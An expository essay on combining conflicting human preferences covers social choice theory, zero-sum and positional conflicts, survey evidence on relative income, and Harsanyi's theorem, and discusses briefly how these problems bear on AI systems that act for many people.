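# Aggregating human preferences when one person's gain is another's loss

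## What does it mean for one person's preference to be costly to another?

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one ranking or choice, as when an electorate picks a mayor, a housing office decides who gets a flat, or a family settles on a holiday. The field that studies it, social choice theory, began in eighteenth-century France with Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field grew rapidly in the twentieth century, in large part through the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow went beyond Condorcet's study of one voting method and asked which of all possible methods meet a few reasonable-looking conditions.

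One person's preference is costly to another when satisfying it leaves the other worse off by his own lights. Aggregation is easy when people's wants are compatible, and it gets hard when they conflict in this way. Whether someone is worse off depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same flat and Ana gets it. Ben has lost nothing he owned, but he is worse off than he would have been had Ana never applied. A claim that Ana's preference was costly to Ben therefore needs to specify the comparison. In bargaining problems, the usual comparison is with the baseline, which is the outcome if the people involved fail to agree.

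### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ana preferring the flat by the river to the flat by the station. "Ana wants a flat" does not state a preference in this sense because it compares nothing, and neither does "the river flat is better", because it does not say whose evaluation it is. It also helps to treat preferences as comparisons of outcomes rather than objects. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm or build a shelter. This matters for conflict because two people can want the same object without wanting incompatible outcomes. If Ana wants the flat for its short commute and Ben wants it for its garden, a different flat might suit one of them just as well.

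A utility function assigns numbers to one person's preferences. In the weakest version, the numbers show only the order of preference. If Ana would rather have the flat to herself than share it, and rather share it than go without, then 3, 2, 1 represents her ranking as well as 100, 2, 1 does. To measure strength as well, theorists use choices between gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined. Ana's best outcome might be set at 10 and her worst at 0. If she is indifferent between sharing the flat for certain and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of having it to herself and a 40 per cent chance of going without, then sharing gets 6. Differences on this scale can be compared, just as a rise from 41°C to 43°C is as large as a rise from 27°C to 29°C, although the zero and the size of a unit are conventions.

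People use their scales differently, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether Ana's 10 stands for more than Ben's 10. To decide that, we need an interpersonal comparison, a claim that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. For example, we might claim that Ana, who has two small children, gains more from the flat than Ben loses by missing it. Most people make such judgments every day, but Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", and his framework does not use them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may need these comparisons to rank whole states of society, even if someone counting ballots does not.

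Comparisons of welfare between people may concern levels (Ben without the flat is worse off than Ana without it) or differences (Ana gains twice what Ben loses). A rule that adds up gains and losses needs only the differences. One method sets everyone's best outcome at 10 and worst at 0, and treats all the tens as equal. This puts someone content with cheap food at the same level as someone satisfied only by caviar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is not obviously fair.

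A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. Because nobody loses, there is no need to compare one person's gain with another's loss. For example, if Ana and Ben each hold the parking space that the other would rather have, swapping makes both better off.

The hard disputes are those that remain after all such swaps. A group's preferences are free of conflict if no two members rank any pair of outcomes in strictly opposite ways. The group can then form a combined preference simply by ranking X above Y if anyone prefers X and treating the remaining pairs as ties. When two members disagree, no single method is plausible in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ways to proceed. People can convert everything into one number and add, as utilitarians do with utility and cost-benefit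 analysts do with money. They can also treat every disagreement as a tie, follow the majority, weigh the matter by intuition, or talk until somebody's preferences change.

### Opposite rankings and equal losses

Game theorists distinguish zero-sum conflicts from those in which the two sides simply want opposite things, though people often call both zero-sum. In *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, Apt and Simon (2022) define a two-person game as strictly competitive if, for any two outcomes, one player does at least as well in the first exactly when the other does at least as well in the second. A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. (Any other fixed total would work too, since a constant can be added to a player's payoffs.) Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game in which each player shows one side of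 a coin, and the first wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses a point to the second if they differ.

Every zero-sum game is strictly competitive, but the reverse is not true. For example, Ana and Ben's situation is strictly competitive but not zero-sum if they can share the flat and both feel about sharing as Ana does above.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
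| Ana has the flat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They share it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Ben has the flat | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| They toss a coin for it | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Ana and Ben rank the first three outcomes in opposite orders, so their conflict is strictly competitive. It is not zero-sum, and changing the zero or unit of either scale cannot make it so, because both would rather share the flat than toss a coin for all of it (last row). They disagree about the plain outcomes but agree about this gamble, so both gain by sharing instead of tossing the coin. If Ana had valued sharing at 4 instead of 6, their values would have summed to 10 in every row, and she would have preferred the coin toss, leaving no joint gain.

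Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, proved the general relation. Suppose the players can randomise, and their preferences are opposed over the resulting lotteries as well as over plain outcomes. Then their utilities satisfy

$$u_2 = -\alpha u_1 + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and rescaling one player's utilities makes the game zero-sum. Game theorists had leaned on this result since the 1950s. Robert Aumann, in a well-known survey of 1987, wrote as if opposition over plain outcomes carried over to lotteries automatically. Khan and colleagues remind their readers that in general it does not, which is exactly what goes wrong in the flat example.

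If Ana and Ben are playing a zero-sum game and we rescale Ana's numbers by doubling them, the payoffs no longer add up to a fixed total, though nothing about Ana has changed. We can find out whether two people rank outcomes in opposite orders by asking each of them separately, but saying that Ana gains *exactly as much as* Ben loses is an interpersonal comparison, which needs a common scale.

Dividing a cake, the standard example of a zero-sum conflict, is zero-sum only if everyone values each slice alike. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half lemon, and Ana values the chocolate half at 8 and the lemon half at 2, while Ben does the reverse. Splitting each flavour equally gives each of them 5, but giving Ana the chocolate and Ben the lemon gives each of them 8. The second division is a Pareto improvement, so we can tell it is better without putting their values on a common scale. Dividing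 a plain cake may not be zero-sum either. Ana and Ben will rank every division in opposite orders, but if a person's third slice is worth less to them than their first, as is usual, the total value changes with the division.

### Four kinds of conflict

The flat that Ana and Ben both want is a rival good, meaning only one of them can have it. Ben would be happy for Ana to live in an identical flat next door, so building one would end their conflict. Much ordinary economic conflict is like this, and more supply eases it.

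Suppose two colleagues each want to outrank the other. Rank is a positional good, meaning that its value to the holder depends on others having less of it. If their employer doubles both salaries and gives both a grander title, each may be glad of the money, but their relative rank stays the same. If they care only about rank, their conflict is strictly competitive, because one can move ahead only if the other falls behind.

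In the third case a man wants his neighbour to fail in business, or to live differently, for example by giving up her religion. BLTC Research's *Preference*, a short page on preference utilitarianism, traces to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin the distinction between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. An external preference can be kind, such as a parent's wish for a child to do well. It is antisocial when it is a wish for the other person to be worse off, as in malice or envy. Wanting the neighbour to change her religion is not necessarily antisocial, since the man may sincerely believe that it would do her good. Social choice theorists call preferences that reach into someone else's private sphere "meddlesome". In the flat case, Ben's disappointment is a side effect of Ana's getting what she wants,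 but the man who wants his neighbour's business to fail wants the loss itself, so no increase in supply could satisfy them both.

Last, suppose one group wants to dam a valley for its electricity and another wants to leave it wild. Neither is trying to take anything that belongs to the other, and neither has to care how the other fares. This is a conflict over a shared world, because there is only one valley and everybody has to live with the same outcome. Dworkin's distinction fits this case awkwardly, because someone who wants the valley wild but never intends to visit has a preference that is arguably about neither what she gets nor what anyone else gets.

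The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Someone can want a flat for the status it brings. A colleague who wants to come first can get there by improving or by seeing the other demoted, and if he welcomes both equally, his wish for rank is hard to tell from a wish for the other's loss. The distinctions still matter for choosing a response, since building more flats is sensible in the first case but useless in the third.

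### Three complaints

"You can't combine preferences that conflict" can express at least three different complaints, and a reply to one leaves the others standing.

Somebody may mean that no combined ranking exists. Condorcet found the classic case in 1785. It arises here if farmland is a third option for the valley and the population divides into equal thirds. The first third ranks the options dam, wild valley, farms; the second ranks them wild valley, farms, dam; and the last ranks them farms, dam, wild valley. Two thirds then prefer the dam to the wild valley, two thirds prefer the wild valley to farms, and two thirds prefer farms to the dam. No ranking from best to worst fits this majority cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is a serious problem for majority voting when preferences form a particular pattern. Adding up utilities never produces a cycle, provided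 that utilities can be compared between people (John Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for adding). A cycle also requires at least three options, so none can arise when two people want a flat that only one of them can have.

A second objection is that a ranking, even if it exists, gives no guidance. If Ana votes for Ana and Ben votes for Ben, majority rule produces a tie. Adding utilities does no better if the conflict is zero-sum, because the total is the same whoever gets the flat. Borda's method, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, turns the valley cycle above into a three-way tie. But a ranking in which everything ties is still coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a cyclic preference cannot guide a choice, but neither can indifference, which nobody thinks is irrational. The people concerned lack a way to break the tie, and a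 coin toss might provide one.

Some ties, though, come from a poor choice of rule. If a group treats every disagreement as a tie, one person's slight preference can cancel the strong preference of ninety-nine others. The rule can also fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose Ana ranks three options X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them Z, X, Y. Both put X above Y, yet under this rule Z ties with both X and Y.

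The third complaint is about fairness, and improving the logic of the ranking doesn't answer it. A ranking can be coherent and decisive and still leave some people worse off. If sixty people want a dam and forty want the valley left wild, majority rule gives the sixty their dam and the forty lose the valley. Votes could instead reflect how much each person has at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that weighting votes in proportion to stakes maximises total utility, which simple majority rule does only if the stakes are equal. If each of the forty stands to lose twice what each of the sixty stands to gain, the wild valley wins by 80 to 60. But then sixty people go without the dam's electricity, and the weighting depends on the interpersonal comparisons that Arrow rejected.

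Designers of AI systems face these problems once a system acts for many people. An assistant that works for Ana alone can find the flat, draft her application and send it before Ben has seen the advertisement, but the landlord still chooses between them. A system that allocates flats for a whole city has to make that choice itself. A chatbot that a company trains on many people's judgments and then offers to everyone also chooses between people, though less visibly, because where they disagree about what a good answer is, the training will favour some of them over others. One might hope to let the people themselves settle such conflicts, either by polling them or, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, by working out what they would agree in wanting if they knew more and had reflected further. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics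 and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views through a social procedure cannot replace the moral work of weighing values against one another. On their account, it only moves that work elsewhere, often out of sight. The work could end up, for example, in the choice of whose judgments to collect and how much each should count.

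## How much of what people want depends on others having less?

Building more flats can end a conflict over flats, but if two colleagues each want to outrank the other, their employer can't satisfy both. If most human wants were like the colleagues', an AI serving everyone could rarely help one person without hurting another. Phil Goetz, who has written about "friendly AI" (AI that serves human values), argued that some human wants are of this kind, and that they make it impossible for an AI to serve everyone.

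Goetz imagined two friendly AIs. One serves people who value things for their own properties, such as a car for its speed or a dinner for its taste. This is hard, but greater wealth makes it easier. The other AI serves people who want to stand above others. It can give each of them a Rolls-Royce, but afterwards they all have the same rank as before. His argument that such an AI must fail goes roughly like this:

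1. Some people value standing above others as an end in itself, and not only for what their rank brings them.
2. One person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls.
3. An AI that serves people must satisfy the basic values they have, and must not swap them for values that are easier to satisfy.
4. Therefore, no AI can give all of these people what they value.

Goetz took his evidence from the memoirs of Hollywood celebrities. The very rich people in these books each wanted to have the longest yacht, whatever its length. He thought such people were a good guide to human desires, because everyone else is too constrained by need and convention to pursue what they want, or even to admit to wanting it. Critics replied that people who care unusually strongly about status are more likely to become celebrities, and that fame may itself change what someone wants. For example, a man may long for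 privacy only because photographers follow him around. The memoirs make it plausible that some people value rank for its own sake, but we can't learn from them how many do, or how much. Goetz himself didn't think anyone valued only rank.

### Do people want rank, or something that rank brings?

One reply to Goetz is that people who chase status actually want a feeling, such as pride or a sense of importance. Plenty of people feel proud and respected without outranking anybody, so perhaps an AI could help everyone feel that way. Goetz answered that some people keep collecting status even when they could trade it for something else. He also argued that the feeling can't be separated from the comparison with others. If conscious experience depends on the brain's computations, removing the comparison from those computations changes the experience.

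The argument about computation seems too strong to me, since a slightly different feeling might satisfy people just as well. But a simpler problem with offering people the feeling is that being the best pianist in town is different from feeling like the best. If Ana would be equally happy with either, her want conflicts with nobody else's. If she wants to be the best, a pill that makes her feel that way leaves her want unsatisfied, though she may not know it. The suggestion that an AI could surround people with artificial inferiors has a similar problem. If the inferiors are conscious, somebody still has to occupy the low ranks. If they aren't, Ana has outranked only puppets, which may not be what she wanted.

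In another reply, one critic argued that people who compulsively boss others around are mostly trying to avoid something painful, because they wrongly believe they will be unsafe or unloved unless they are in charge. Correcting this belief, the critic held, would remove the wish to dominate without changing what they value. The critic made exceptions for psychopaths and for people who seek power as a means to something else. Goetz objected that the critic was telling people to have different values instead of serving the ones they have. The critic also called the wish to dominate "unhealthy" in everyone outside those exceptions, which seems to assert the critic's own values.

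Despite these objections, I think the critic has a point, because people can be wrong about what their actions will achieve. Suppose Ben wants to outrank his colleagues because he believes the company will dismiss everyone but the top performer. If the company guarantees his job and he loses interest in his rank, he never valued rank for its own sake. But he might still want to come first. Goetz argued in another essay that there is no clear line between a value and a mistaken habit. For example, people like sugar and fat because these once meant good nutrition, yet we count the liking as a real preference, not an error about nutrition. A taste for rank could have a similar history. So the critic's reply covers people who want rank because of a belief we can check, but not people who simply enjoy being on top.

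Some of Goetz's readers hoped that people would persuade one another to take up pursuits where everyone can do well. One of them said he would trust humans to do this but wouldn't want an AI to go around converting the world. He accepted that Goetz might call even this unfriendly. That complaint would be fair if an AI did the persuading, but it is weaker if people change each other's minds, because the AI can then serve whatever values they end up with. We don't know that those values would be compatible.

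Some have also suggested that people settle for enough rather than seeking the most they could have. For instance, they look for the best partner they think they can get, not the best in the world. How much this reduces conflict depends on what counts as enough. Everyone might have a comfortable home, but if enough means being above average in a group, some people must miss out.

### More ladders, or a better life at the bottom

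Within a single ranking, one person can rise only if another falls, but people belong to many rankings. Fred can be the town's best pianist while Jim is its best engineer and Sheila its best chef. If each cares mainly about their own field, all three can come first where it matters to them, much as with the cake that was half chocolate and half lemon.

This has limits, because being the best at something may be worth less when there are ten thousand things to be best at. Some rankings, such as wealth or fame, also include everyone, whatever else they compete at, and a champion of an online game may know that most people don't admire him for it. It isn't clear that people can choose which rankings to care about. Still, as people's interests diverge, the total amount of rank that matters to them becomes less fixed.

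The reply that I find most convincing accepts that rank is scarce and asks what follows. An AI can leave everyone better off without giving anyone all that they want. Imagine that people go on playing status games for ever and that half of them always lose. The losers could still be healthier, safer and richer than they are today, and they might much prefer losing in that world to losing in this one. One proposal along these lines would satisfy everybody's other wants as far as possible while leaving the existing order of rank alone. If nobody cares about how far ahead they are, only about their place in the order, this is a Pareto improvement. (It also freezes today's hierarchy in place, which people near the bottom might reasonably resent.)

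This reply fails for someone who cares about rank so much that no other benefit makes up for losing it. A dictator might live more comfortably in an open and prosperous country, yet keep the borders shut because he would lose power if they opened. So how serious Goetz's problem is depends on how much people value rank compared with everything else, which surveys can try to measure.

### Would you rather be richer, or richer than others?

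The public health researchers Sara Solnick and David Hemenway gave a twelve-question survey to 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health, according to Harvard Magazine. It asked them to choose between two imaginary worlds. In the first, you have twice as much as other people. In the second, you have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48 per cent chose the first world, where they would be poorer but have more than others.

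We can put numbers on the choice, and add a third world that some researchers include for a reason given below.

| World | Your income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Richer but behind | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Equal | 50,000 | 50,000 |

It is tempting to conclude that half of these people cared more about rank than about money. The answers don't show this, as a simple model makes clear. Let $x$ be a person's own income and $y$ the average income of the people she compares herself with. Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of what she gets from extra income comes from being further ahead of them, and the rest comes from the income itself. Then her utility is

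$$u = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,(x - y) = x - \gamma y.$$

She ignores other people's incomes if $\gamma = 0$ and cares only about the gap if $\gamma = 1$. In thousands, being ahead gives her $50 - 25\gamma$ and being richer but behind gives her $100 - 200\gamma$. She prefers to be ahead when $175\gamma > 50$, so when $\gamma$ is above about 0.29. If people care about ratios of income instead of differences, the threshold is one third. So someone can give the positional answer even though most of her benefit from a rise in income doesn't depend on other people.

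The model also shows when Goetz's impossibility would hold. Suppose that everybody has the same $\gamma$ and compares themselves with everybody else, and that we may add up their utilities. Then the total is

$$\sum_i u_i = (1-\gamma)\sum_i x_i.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the total is zero whatever anyone earns, so the conflict is zero-sum and growth doesn't help. At any lower value, growth that reaches everyone makes everyone better off, although by less than if they ignored each other. Francisco Alpizar and colleagues estimated in 2005 that about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income comes from the rise in relative income. With $\gamma = 0.45$, a rise of 1,000 for everybody is worth as much to each person as a rise of 550 for that person alone. If Ana and Ben compare themselves only with each other and only Ana gets the 1,000, Ben is as much worse off as if his own income had fallen by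 450.

This estimate averages people's hypothetical choices, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure. But it suggests a position between Goetz's impossible task and the view that only absolute income matters. An assistant that helps only Ana get a higher salary makes Ben worse off, but one that helps both of them leaves both better off.

### Which goods, and which people?

How positional people are depends a lot on what they are asked about. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes several published findings. In 1998 Solnick and Hemenway found that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least. In 2005 they reported that health and safety were among the least positional. They also found that people were more positional about good things, such as playgrounds in their neighbourhood, than about bad things,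 such as potholes or unpleasant dental work.

This makes sense given what people use these things for. Being safe from fire is worth about as much to Ana if her neighbours are safe too (perhaps more, if the houses are close together). But if looks help her mainly in competing with others, for example for a partner, then improving everybody's looks would help her less than improving hers alone. Visibility may matter too, since surveys of this kind have tended to find that people are more positional about houses and cars than about things others can't easily see, such as free time.

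Some of the findings conflict. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 subjects gave positional answers more often about public goods than about private ones, whereas other research puts public goods among the less positional. The evidence on who is positional is also mixed. *Mea Culpa* quotes research in which women cared more about relative income and consumption than men did, and in which students of economics, law and social sciences gave more positional answers than students of technology and natural sciences. But Solnick and Hemenway found no significant influence of age, gender or income in their 2005 study. Goetz noticed a difference between the men and women in his memoirs but didn't claim that it held in general, and these surveys give no firm reason to think it does.

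### Can we trust answers about imaginary worlds?

Someone who doesn't care about rank might still choose to be poorer and ahead, for example because she dislikes inequality. In the table, the gap between her and the others is 25,000 when she is ahead but 100,000 when she is behind. Some researchers therefore also offer the equal world, where her own income is the same as when she is ahead. An egalitarian should choose it. Someone who still prefers to be ahead wants others to have less even though it adds nothing to her own income.

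Alternatively, respondents may be thinking about what their money would buy. If everyone else earned 200,000, the flats by the river might cost more, and a person on 100,000 could end up with a worse flat than she would have had on 50,000 in a poorer world. Competing with the others for flats would give her a good reason to want a higher relative income, even if she never thought about status. Researchers can ask respondents to assume that prices stay the same, but it is hard to know whether they manage to.

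*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* makes a more sweeping objection. It argues that answers to these surveys depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices reveal an interest in real income, not relative income. The point about survey design seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any single percentage. The appeal to actual choices is harder to assess. Someone who takes a better-paid job usually becomes richer and moves up in rank at the same time, so we can't tell from her choice which she wanted. A better test would be whether people leave a poor town, where they are well off, for a rich city where they will earn more but rank lower. Many people do, but we should expect this from anyone whose $\gamma$ is fairly low, not only from people who don't care about rank. A person who moves may also go on comparing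 herself with the friends she left behind.

Researchers can avoid imaginary worlds by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives and checking whether the answers depend on what others around them earn. The economist Erzo Luttmer took this approach with neighbours' earnings. He notes that in 1920 Arthur Pigou approvingly quoted John Stuart Mill's remark that "men do not desire to be rich, but richer than other men." Taken literally, this means that $\gamma = 1$.

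Studies of satisfaction support a weaker claim. Several, including Luttmer's, have found that people in rich Western countries are less satisfied when relevant others earn more. Research in the United States that compared people with others their own age found that both absolute and relative income are linked to happiness, and that relative income matters more. Results are more mixed in developing and formerly communist countries. One plausible reason is that when an economy is changing fast, a neighbour's new wealth can be good news because it suggests that you might soon become richer too.

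An advantage of these studies is that nobody has to imagine anything. But people choose where to live, and those with rich neighbours may differ from others in ways that affect their satisfaction. Rich neighbours also push up rents, so even a reliable link between Ana's earnings and Ben's dissatisfaction could come from competition for housing as well as from wounded pride.

Whom people compare themselves with also matters. National statistics on inequality may mean little to someone who compares himself mostly with colleagues, neighbours and old classmates. If Ben is like this, doubling the income of Ana, who works at the next desk, may leave him feeling much worse off, while doubling the income of a stranger on another continent won't affect him. The wider the population a system serves, the smaller the share of it that any one person sees as rivals, though each person still has rivals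 close by.

### When people only think they are in conflict

People can also oppose each other's success because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it will make them poorer. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) measured how common such beliefs are by surveying about 20,400 US residents online in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. The sample was broadly representative of the country by age, gender, race, state and income. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale: that when one ethnic group gets richer, it is generally at the expense of other groups; that when non-citizens gain, it is at the expense of citizens; that when one country makes more money from trade, another makes less; and that when one income class grows wealthier, it is usually at the expense of the others.

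Most answers clustered around the middle of the scale, except on the statement about income classes, where "agree" was the most common response. People who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues took this as evidence of a general outlook and combined the four answers into an index that runs from 0 (least zero-sum) to 1. The idea goes back to the anthropologist George Foster, who in the 1960s described an "image of limited good" in rural Mexico, where people assumed that total wealth was fixed and that effort and exchange only moved it around.

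Such beliefs affect what people want from government. More zero-sum respondents gave more support to redistribution and to affirmative action for women and African Americans, but also wanted tighter limits on immigration. Democrats were more zero-sum about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans were more zero-sum about citizenship. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), a summary of the research, suggests that Donald Trump's rhetoric pitting immigrants against native-born citizens, and China against the United States, may have appealed to zero-sum thinkers across the political spectrum.

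Believing that someone else's gain is your loss is different from wanting to be ahead of them. Suppose Ben wants fewer immigrants because he thinks whatever they earn comes out of his own wages. He need not care about rank or wish anyone ill. If he is wrong, he and the immigrants have no conflict over wages, and he might drop his objection once he learned this. A system that asked only which policies people favour would record a clash of preferences, even though part of the disagreement is about facts. Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what people would want if they knew more is most promising in cases like this. Knowing more would do much less to change the preferences of someone who already understands that his neighbour's gains cost him no money and resents them anyway.

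Some zero-sum beliefs may be accurate. Chinoy and colleagues describe slavery as inherently zero-sum, or arguably worse, and they found that Black respondents were the most zero-sum racial group on average. Black respondents with enslaved ancestors were more zero-sum still. Respondents whose families had moved up in income over the generations were less zero-sum, as were immigrants and their children. In World Values Survey data from 72 countries, people who grew up during faster economic growth were also less zero-sum as adults. These are correlations, and such families differ in many other ways. But they fit the idea that people learn from experience whether others' gains tend to mean losses for them, and may keep that belief after conditions change.

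The survey's wording is somewhat ambiguous. Chinoy and colleagues intended "at the expense of other groups" to mean that the others end up with less money. But someone who cares about relative standing might agree because the others fall behind, even if their incomes don't change. The statement about trade avoids this ambiguity because it refers to the other country making less money, though respondents also chose "neither agree nor disagree" most often for that statement. The index probably reflects some concern about relative standing as well as the belief it is meant to measure.

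### From wanting rank to wanting harm

In the model of relative income, if $\gamma = 0.45$ and Ben compares himself only with Ana, he gains as much when she loses 1,000 as he would from earning 450 more. He should therefore be willing to pay up to 450 to make her lose it. The model assigns the same preferences to a man who likes being ahead and a man who likes to see his neighbour fail.

In practice they may behave quite differently. Ben could feel a pang when Ana gets a rise and still think it would be disgraceful to sabotage her. He might also enjoy a lead he had earned but not one he got by wrecking her work. If so, the model is too crude to describe him, because it includes only people's incomes and not how they came by them. Choosing an imaginary world in which others have less is therefore weak evidence of malice. Even the respondent who prefers being ahead to equality has only said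 which world she likes better, without having to take anything from anybody.

Zero-sum beliefs can plausibly lead to ill will. Someone who thinks the village's harvest is fixed will see his neighbour's full barn as the reason his own is half empty. Foster connected the image of limited good with envy, witchcraft beliefs and fear of the evil eye, which Chinoy and colleagues say are particularly common in developing countries. This resentment might fade if the belief did, but it can also become a habit that no longer depends on the belief, and then it is an antisocial preference in the full sense. Surveys can't settle whether such a preference should count at all, because that is a moral question.

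### How strong is the premise about rank?

Some people probably do value standing above others for its own sake, as Goetz assumes. So many people choose to be ahead in surveys, and so many studies find that others' incomes matter to satisfaction, that competition over housing or confusion about the questions can't explain all of it. I'm much less sure how many people feel this way. Solnick and Hemenway's 48 per cent comes from one school of public health, and their question doesn't distinguish people who care only about rank from people who give it a third of the weight.

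Goetz's conclusion also requires that rank be most of what people value, or at least that they refuse to trade it for anything else. The evidence suggests otherwise for a large part of life. People mostly seem to want more health, safety and free time for themselves, whatever others have. An AI that cured a disease would therefore largely avoid Goetz's problem.

The problem would arise with goods such as intelligence and looks, where surveys find that people care most about how they compare with others. Suppose an AI tutor makes every child in a city better at mathematics. The children benefit from knowing more mathematics, and the city may gain some good engineers. But parents who hoped for a place at the best school are no closer to getting one, because the school admits as many children as before.

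## Does conflict make a combined preference incoherent?

When two families want the last place at a school, any decision will disappoint one of them, but the city can still have a consistent way to decide. A ranking of outcomes is coherent if it has no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and if it treats gambles consistently. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi worked out what form a coherent combined preference must take, and his result applies whether people mostly agree or disagree about everything.

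### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms. A person can compare any two lotteries. Her comparisons are transitive, so they never form a cycle. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after the same chance of a third is mixed into both (independence). And no outcome is so good or bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Harsanyi also assumed that society's preferences obey these axioms, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is.

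It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant that never affects a choice:

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n.$$

Harsanyi used "society's preferences" to mean those that a particular person has when judging what is good for everyone, so two officials could each satisfy the theorem with different weights. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a "friendly AI" making such judgements and concludes that the AI, too, must maximise some weighted sum.

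The proof has three steps, shown here for two people. First, if two lotteries give Ana the same expected utility and do the same for Ben, both people are indifferent between them, and society must be too. So society's utility depends only on Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, $(u_1, u_2)$. Second, if a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each expected utility (Ana's, Ben's and society's) is halfway between its values for the two lotteries, because all three obey the same axioms. A biased coin works the same way. Third, the graph of a function that always behaves like this is a plane, possibly tilted, so society's utility is a weighted sum of $u_1$ and $u_2$ plus a constant.

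Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more intuitive version. In one arrangement, a coin flip decides whether Ana and Ben both get a prize or neither does. In another, it decides which one of them gets a prize. Each has an even chance of a prize either way, so both are indifferent between the arrangements, and society must be too. The value to society of both getting a prize therefore equals the value of only Ana getting one plus the value of only Ben getting one.

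Someone who cares about equality may object at this point, because the first arrangement never leaves one person with a prize and the other without. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. If society is indifferent between giving a flat to Ana and giving it to Ben, the independence axiom requires it to be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide, yet many people think the toss is fairer. These are serious reasons to doubt that society should obey the axioms, but they aren't reasons to think that a society that obeys them will contradict itself when its members disagree.

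### When two people want exact opposites

Suppose Ana and Ben are exact opposites, so that $u_2 = -u_1$. With weight $a$ on Ana and $b$ on Ben, society's utility is

$$a u_1 + b u_2 = (a - b)\,u_1.$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, society agrees with Ana about everything. If $b$ is larger, it agrees with Ben about everything, and if the two are equal, it is indifferent between all outcomes. All three preferences are coherent, so society can have a combined preference even when Ana and Ben are totally opposed.

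The theorem doesn't determine which of the three to adopt. Normally, a good combined preference should also favour every Pareto improvement. Harsanyi's original assumptions don't guarantee this, and they even permit negative weights, which some people would like to give to hostile parties. He noted that ruling out negative weights takes an extra postulate. But when two people's preferences are exactly opposed, there are no Pareto improvements, so the extra postulate rules out nothing. If the city always sides with Ana, weights of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben describe its policy, and so do weights of 100 and 99. Ben loses every time, even though his weight is positive in both cases and nearly equal to Ana's in the second.

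In the earlier flat example, by contrast, having the flat is worth 10 to either of them, going without is worth 0, and sharing is worth 6 to each. Giving the flat to Ana has a weighted total of $10a$, and sharing has $6(a+b)$. Ana gets the whole flat only if her weight is more than one and a half times Ben's. They share if the ratio of their weights is between two thirds and one and a half. A planner with only a rough idea of the right weights would still get a definite answer, and small errors in the weights wouldn't change it.

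If Ana values sharing at 4 instead of 6, her preferences and Ben's are exact opposites again. With equal weights, all the options tie. Raising either person's weight by 1 per cent gives that person the whole flat. A coherent combined preference can therefore be extremely sensitive to small errors in the weights, and it is most sensitive when no joint gain is possible.

The theorem also assumes that people agree about probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben each value sharing the flat at 5, but could play chess for it instead. Each is 70 per cent sure of winning, so each expects 7 from the match and prefers it to sharing. But whatever the true odds are, their expected utilities add up to 10, the same as if they share. They agree to play only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. Harsanyi's result generally fails when beliefs differ like this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention that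 some philosophers respond by requiring society to follow unanimous preferences over outcomes but not over gambles.

### Ten against six

When two people's preferences are exact opposites, the weights decide the outcome, so we need to know where the weights come from. Suppose getting the flat is worth 10 to Ana and 6 to Ben, and missing it is worth 0 to both. With equal weights, Ana gets the flat. If we rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the result is a tie. Both sets of numbers describe the same preferences, so we can't tell from the preferences which set to add up. Equal weights on the second scale are the same as weights of 1 for Ana and 1.67 for Ben on the first.

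Asking people more questions about their preferences doesn't solve this. Suppose Ana wants a window open and Ben wants it shut. He might be slightly chilly, or the pollen might give him a severe asthma attack. We could find out what risks he would take to keep the window shut, but his answers would only compare an open window with other things that matter to him, not his discomfort with Ana's.

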